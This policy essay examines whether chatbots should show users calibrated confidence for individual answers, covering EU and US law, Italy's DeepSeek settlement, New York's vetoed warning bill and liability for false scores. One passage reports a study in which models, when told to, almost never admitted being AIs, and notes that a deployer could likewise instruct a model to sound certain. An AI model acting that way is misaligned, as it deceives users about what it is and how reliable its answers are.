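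The norm would also have to specify how many answers to grade. Suppose answers marked 85% were right 85% of the time, and an update lowers this to 80%. An auditor could raise an alarm whenever the result falls below the 95% range expected at the old accuracy. This would catch the drop only about a third of the time with 100 graded answers, but nearly four times in five with 400. The auditor would need that many answers for each confidence level and each group, so a display with two or three levels would need far fewer graded answers than one with a hundred.

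Not all of this information has to appear beside the dose. Spiegelhalter describes Predict, a website that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery. It starts with a short verbal summary, then offers charts, methods, mathematics and code for readers who want more. A chatbot could put one line beside the dose, such as "Right in 85 of 100 tests on starting doses, wrong in 15", and link it to the test results. Auditors would get the graded answers and raw scores.

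A minimum transparency norm wouldn't require companies to show users a chain of thought, because the evidence that seeing one helps users is weak. A company that shows one should state whether the text is the raw chain, a summary, or an explanation written afterward. It should also give auditors the raw chain so they can check whether the displayed text leaves out important doubts.

### A dose, a moral question and a long task

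A company could meet all six requirements for the labetalol dose. The product text defines the right answer, and an auditor can grade hundreds of answers against it. Missing patient history makes this harder. If the chatbot doesn't know the patient's age, the company must either count the usual adult dose as wrong for an older patient or limit the score to patients with no special circumstances and state that limit beside the dose.

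Suppose a user asks instead whether assisted dying should be legal. The verdict, like other value judgements, can't meet the first requirement, so the norm should allow a score only on factual claims in the reply, such as which countries permit assisted dying. The company could score the verdict by its agreement with a panel of philosophers, but that score would only reflect the panel's opinions.

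The company could still disclose how often the model takes the same side when users reword the question or mention their politics. That figure would describe the model's leanings, and outsiders could check it. Reasons are also more useful for a moral question than for a drug dose, since a reader can assess a moral argument whether or not it produced the model's verdict. The earlier version of the Spec that Zvi outlined had rules about taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from across a spectrum of opinion. Those rules suit a moral question better than a confidence percentage does.

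Small chances of error add up over a long task. Suppose the patient asks an agent, a model that operates other software, to reorder her medicines, cancel one that her doctor has stopped and book a blood-pressure check. If the task takes 50 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of no error is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, assuming that errors are independent. Even if the agent catches and repairs half its errors, the chance of finishing with none uncorrected is only about 78%. A display of "99%" at every step could be perfectly calibrated and still badly mislead the patient about the whole task.

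An agent's confidence figure should therefore refer to completing the whole task without harmful side effects, and it should be tested on tasks of similar length. Grading 400 such tasks would take far more work than grading 400 doses, and a result could become outdated when a pharmacy redesigns its website. Until someone has done this testing, the company has no basis for showing an overall percentage.

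The patient also needs to know that the agent is unsure before it acts, because a low confidence score comes too late once the agent has cancelled the wrong medicine. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles to its Spec that tell agents to stay within an agreed scope, prefer reversible approaches and disclose irreversible actions. A norm for agents could build on these by requiring the agent to pause before a consequential step, show which medicine it is about to cancel and on what evidence, and ask the patient to confirm. The company should also keep a log of the agent's actions, so that an auditor can compare it with the pharmacy's records without relying on the agent's account of its reasoning.

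## What the law requires, and the options for a mandate

In late November 2026, companies could offer chatbots in the EU and the US without telling users how likely an answer was to be right. The EU's AI Act and data protection law don't require it, and neither do the main US federal rules on health software. The closest legal duties are owed to organisations that use AI systems, or to people whose loan or job application an AI system helped to decide, so they don't cover a patient who asks a chatbot about labetalol.

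| Measure | Who gets the information | What they get | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Measured accuracy and known limits | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | People who talk to an AI system | Notice that it is an AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain AI-assisted decisions | An explanation of the AI's role | Of doubtful use before December 2027 |
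| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to automated decisions | The logic behind the decision | In force |
| New York bill A3411-B | All users | Notice that outputs may be inaccurate | Vetoed |

### Accuracy figures for hospitals and banks

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Others, including many medical devices, are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of those products.

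Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state the level and how the company measured it. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* says the information companies give deployers should be free of "misunderstandings or misleading statements".

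Under the Act, a deployer is anyone who uses the system in a professional capacity. El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations*, quote the draft definition, which excludes anyone using a system for "a personal non-professional activity". The term therefore covers a hospital but not a patient at home. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market.

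Article 13 also requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A hospital could argue that its doctors can't interpret a suggested diagnosis without knowing how confident the system is. This is probably the best basis in the Act for requiring answer-level confidence, but the article lets the provider choose the method, and the information would go to the hospital.

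The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems classed by their use and to August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission can also limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. If a company sold one to doctors as a tool for setting doses, it would probably count as a medical device, and the high-risk duties would apply from August 2028. A general chatbot that gives a patient identical dosing advice mostly falls outside the high-risk category, as long as its provider doesn't present it as a medical tool.

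### Notices and explanations

General chatbots do fall under Article 50. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content in a form that software can detect. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the date these duties began to apply, though the Omnibus gives providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the telecoms regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement does not affect the duty to identify the AI. But both duties concern where the text came from, so a chatbot can comply with them and still recommend 200 mg twice a day without indicating how confident it is.

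Article 86 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act's official text, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision has a serious adverse effect on them. The Omnibus didn't postpone this right, but it did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems. Until those rules apply, the right may not cover any system, including one used to refuse someone a loan.

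An older right, in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian woman had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated check found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company behind the check had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

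That ruling would help people challenge secretive companies, but it does little for someone asking a chatbot about a drug. The chatbot hasn't made a decision about the patient, who can ignore its answer. An explanation of how a score was calculated also doesn't show whether the score is accurate. A lender could explain exactly how it calculated a 5% risk of default even if a fifth of the borrowers with that score defaulted.

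### What Italy obtained from DeepSeek

Consumer protection law has gone further than the AI Act in practice. In April 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened proceedings against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for telling users too little about false outputs. DeepSeek replied that no company had eliminated these errors and that it already warned users. The notice beneath its chat box, which appeared in English even for Italian users, read "Generated by AI, for reference only". Answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law carried a similar warning.

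According to the Italian Competition Authority (2025), DeepSeek then offered to change its screens. A permanent notice in Italian would tell users to always check the answers because they may contain inaccuracies, and would link to fuller terms. The same warning would appear before registration, and medical, legal and financial answers would carry an extra warning. DeepSeek also promised to reduce false outputs through better training data, further training and access to current sources. The authority judged the new wording clearer, partly because of the word "always". It made the commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. If DeepSeek breaks them, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million.

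Another Italian regulator, AGCom, had claimed the case, arguing that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so came under the EU's Digital Services Act. To test this, the competition authority typed "Hi, how are you?" into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The authority kept the case, but the dispute shows that it is still unclear which regulator would enforce a rule on chatbot answers.

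In April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced similar outcomes for the French developer Mistral and for NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, a page by the law firm BDK Advokati, points out that the AI Act itself would not have obliged DeepSeek or NOVA AI's owner to warn about false outputs.

Of these measures, the extra notice in medical answers comes closest to answer-level disclosure. But the subject of the question triggers it, so it would appear beside both 100 mg and 200 mg. It can remind the patient that drug doses need checking, but it doesn't show which dose is doubtful.

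### New York's notice, and the federal rules

New York's legislature passed a similar rule by a near-unanimous vote in 2026. Meta's chatbot had invented sexual harassment allegations against state lawmakers, including two of the bill's sponsors. The final text, the New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), required a clear and conspicuous notice that a system's outputs may be inaccurate, with a penalty of up to $1,000 for each user who didn't get the notice. A lawyer quoted in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement* thought it would probably be the first such law in the country.

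Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she objected because it required the same notice on every generative system, including those that make art not meant to be factual, and might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, although ChatGPT already displays such a notice. One sponsor, Clyde Vanel, hopes to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

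The trade association CCIA (2026) had asked for the veto in August. It objected to terms such as "inappropriate" and "consistently", which appeared in an earlier draft but not in the final text. Other complaints still applied, because the bill didn't specify how a voice assistant could "display" a notice or what counted as a separate "instance" of failing to give one. CCIA also argued that courts allow compulsory warnings only where the science is undisputed, as with cigarettes.

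This overstates the legal obstacle. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual, uncontroversial information in lawyers' advertisements without demanding scientific certainty. It is debatable how far that reasoning extends to what a chatbot displays, but hardly anyone disputes that chatbots make mistakes. A required confidence figure, such as "85%", would be easier to challenge than a general warning about mistakes, because the figure depends on which questions the company tested.

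Federal health rules are mainly for professionals. A 2016 statute exempts software that makes recommendations to a doctor from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients, but general chatbots usually fall outside device law anyway because their makers don't offer them for diagnosis or treatment. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance recommending that labelling for the AI devices it regulates describe their performance and limitations, but its guidance isn't binding.

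Separate federal rules require certified health-record software to let clinicians see how a prediction tool supplied with it performed in testing. The rules concern the tool as a whole and don't require a confidence figure for each patient. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these rules.

The official American text closest to the idea of answer-level confidence is voluntary. In 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed "knowledge limits" among its four principles of explainable AI. Under this principle, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The principle doesn't set a confidence threshold, and a developer could follow it by withholding doubtful answers without showing users a score.

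### Five possible mandates

Legislators who wanted to go further could choose among at least five duties, which would fall on different companies.

| Mandate | Benefit to users | Ease of checking | Room for gaming | Small and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Small | Very easy | Vague wording, small print | Cheap, but model weights have no screen |
| Published calibration report | Indirect | Moderate, given unseen questions | Easy questions, extra refusals | High fixed cost unless they share tests |
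| Access to signals for deployers and researchers | Indirect | Easy | Blurred, slow or expensive access | Open-weight developers mostly comply already |
| Display in high-stakes uses | Potentially large | Feasible in a narrow field | Narrow reading of "high-stakes" | Heavy for small health services |
| Display everywhere | Uneven | Very hard | Widest | Heaviest |

A general warning is the only one of the five options that a regulator can check by looking at the screen. It also adds the least, because many chatbots already have one and it doesn't show a patient which answers to doubt. A company can keep the warning vague, as DeepSeek did with its old "For reference only" notice, which didn't mention errors.

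Clinics and journalists could use calibration reports to compare products. The amount of grading depends on the number of groups and confidence levels. A display with three levels and five groups of drugs would need 6,000 graded answers, at about 400 for each level in each group. If a pharmacist took two minutes over each answer, one round would take 200 hours. The work would be the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. A public body could reduce this burden by grading every company's answers to one secret set of questions, which would also stop companies from choosing easy questions.

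A duty to provide access to confidence signals would reverse the usual effect on competition. It would mainly affect large developers that have closed their interfaces, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can already read its token probabilities. A regulator could check compliance by sending a request and checking whether the response includes a score. To address developers' fear of copying, the law could limit detailed probabilities to approved researchers and give deployers a coarse score for each answer. Patients would benefit only if someone then built a good way to display the scores.

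The European Union's Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office order companies within its remit to give access to their systems and explain them, and to appoint independent auditors. But the office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which sets no standard for the calibration of a chatbot's answers. A future law could set one and rely on the existing powers.

Limiting a display to high-stakes uses requires a definition of high stakes. The AI Act's list is unsuitable because it classifies systems by their intended purpose, and a patient can ask a dangerous question of a system meant for writing emails. The definition would have to be based on the subject of the question. DeepSeek's notices suggest that this is feasible, since its software already identifies medical, legal and financial questions. A company might classify a question about doses as "wellness" to avoid labelling it,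 but an auditor could detect this by sending a few hundred questions and counting the missing labels.

Patients might also assume that an unscored answer about diet is safe, a risk El Ali and colleagues call the "implied truth effect". The rule would need to make companies say that unscored answers haven't been tested.

Requiring a score everywhere would repeat on a larger scale the problem Hochul saw in the New York bill. A law could exempt poems and other answers that can't be right or wrong, but then the company would decide millions of times a day which sentences count as factual, and regulators could check only a tiny sample of those decisions.

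Any rule that requires something to be displayed must also name the party that controls the screen. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for notices that identify a chatbot as an AI, which deployers can leave out. With open-weight models, there may also be no central interface for a regulator to inspect. The paper favors having the model itself say it is an AI whenever a user asks. In the paper's tests, models often did so under ordinary instructions, but much less often when playing a role, and almost never when told to hide that they were AIs.

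A similar rule could require models to answer honestly when a user asks how sure they are. This would suit voice assistants, which have nowhere to put a badge. The rule would be weaker for confidence than for identity. Developers can train a model to give the same true answer whenever someone asks "Are you an AI?", but the right answer to "How sure are you?" depends on the question. Users who have no doubts about an answer also won't ask. And a deployer could tell the model to sound certain, as Gausen and colleagues told theirs to deny being an AI.

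For open-weight models, it makes more sense to put the duty on whoever offers the service than on whoever released the weights. The developer can test the version it publishes, but further training by someone else can change the answers and their calibration. The New York bill would have covered any "owner, licensee or operator", and JD Supra's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* notes that it seemed to cover tools a company uses only internally. Such broad coverage is a nuisance when the duty is to show a one-line notice, but if the duty were to grade 6,000 answers, it could stop a small clinic from running its own model.

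### Whether to legislate now

Most people arguing for legislation now want a general warning. Vanel says "some sort of disclosure is important" and is willing to negotiate the form. Neither his bill nor the Italian authority's settlements required systems to show how confident the model is in individual answers. Researchers such as Bhatt and Pinhanez want systems to show uncertainty, but they argue for it mainly as good design.

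Still, legislators have a reasonable case for acting soon on the more ambitious options. Patients already take advice from chatbots, and companies have a reason not to be the first to express uncertainty, because customers dislike hedging. Developers are also removing token probabilities from their interfaces, which makes it harder for outsiders to build and test alternatives. The companies that hold most of the data have little reason to produce better evidence while legislators wait for it.

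Part of the industry's case for waiting is that the proposed rules are too vague and broad, an argument that NetChoice, another trade association, makes in its *Letter of Opposition to New York A3411-A*. CCIA adds that people ignore warnings they see too often, citing research on cookie notices and nurses' equipment alarms. This is a fair objection to a permanent banner but a poor one to a mark that appears only on doubtful answers, since its rarity would help people notice it. Both associations represent companies that would bear the costs, and DeepSeek and Mistral had already agreed to similar notices in Italy when CCIA wrote its letter.

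The EU's experience is a stronger reason for caution. Legislators wrote duties for high-risk systems and left the technical standards for later. The standards were late, as were the national bodies meant to assess compliance, and the EU concedes in the Omnibus that the burden was heavier than expected. A law requiring "calibrated confidence" now would have the same problem. No official test yet defines the term for chatbots, so each company could choose a test that suited it.

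Calibration reports and access to signals are the better candidates for early legislation because they would produce the evidence needed to design a display without putting an untested one in front of patients. Reports should begin in a narrow field with clear answers, such as starting doses. A display could follow in that field once the reports showed that the scores separated right answers from wrong ones and a trial showed that patients used them well. The law should set a date for deciding on the display, or the decision could be postponed indefinitely.

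### Liability for a false score

Suppose a chatbot marks its labetalol answer "right in 90 of 100 tests", when the true figure is 70. The patient takes 200 mg, faints and breaks a wrist. The company may have broken consumer law by showing the label, even if no one had been hurt. The EU directive on unfair commercial practices treats false claims about a product's test results as potentially misleading, and this label is such a claim.

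American authorities have already acted against false accuracy figures for whole systems. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put it at 53% on general text. In 2024, Texas settled a case with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries to hospitals and claimed a severe error rate below one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing. More recently, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it harmed children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A false figure beside each answer would be easier for such authorities to act against than a vague tone of certainty.

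The injured patient would have a harder time than the regulator, first because it is difficult to prove that the confidence label was inaccurate. One wrong answer marked 90% isn't enough, because about one in ten such answers should be wrong. If the label were accurate, three or more errors in ten answers would still happen about 7% of the time, but the chance of 30 or more errors in a hundred would be below one in a million. So the patient needs the company's records, or an outside test of many answers with the same label.

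Causation is also hard to prove. If this patient would have looked up any dose labeled less than 80% likely to be right, the false label of 90% kept them from checking, and an honest label of 70% would not have. If they would have checked only below 50%, the honest label would have changed nothing. A court can't observe a patient's threshold directly, but it could look at whether the patient usually opened the sources when the label was low.

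The EU's new product liability directive may make claims easier to prove. It covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. Courts must also consider how the company presented and labelled a product when they judge whether it is defective. The directive says that information as such is not a product, so it is unclear whether a wrong dose in a chatbot's reply counts as a defect. A label that overstates how confident the model is looks more like a fault in the software's presentation.

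Responsibility may also be split between companies. If a developer supplies token probabilities and a deployer turns them into a badge reading "90% likely to be correct", the deployer has made the claim about correctness. The developer did not say that a probability of 0.9 for the token "100" meant a 90% chance of a safe dose. This changes if the developer sells the figure as a calibrated score, or updates the model without telling deployers that the old calibration no longer holds.

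These rules give companies a reason not to show confidence scores. A company can be sued over a false score, but if it shows none, it makes no numerical claim that anyone can test. Legislators could counter this by protecting companies that follow an approved test, publish the results and repeat the test after each update. The protection should cover honest errors in the score but not change who is responsible for the wrong dose. Otherwise a company could avoid liability for bad medical advice by showing an accurate confidence score of 60% beside it.
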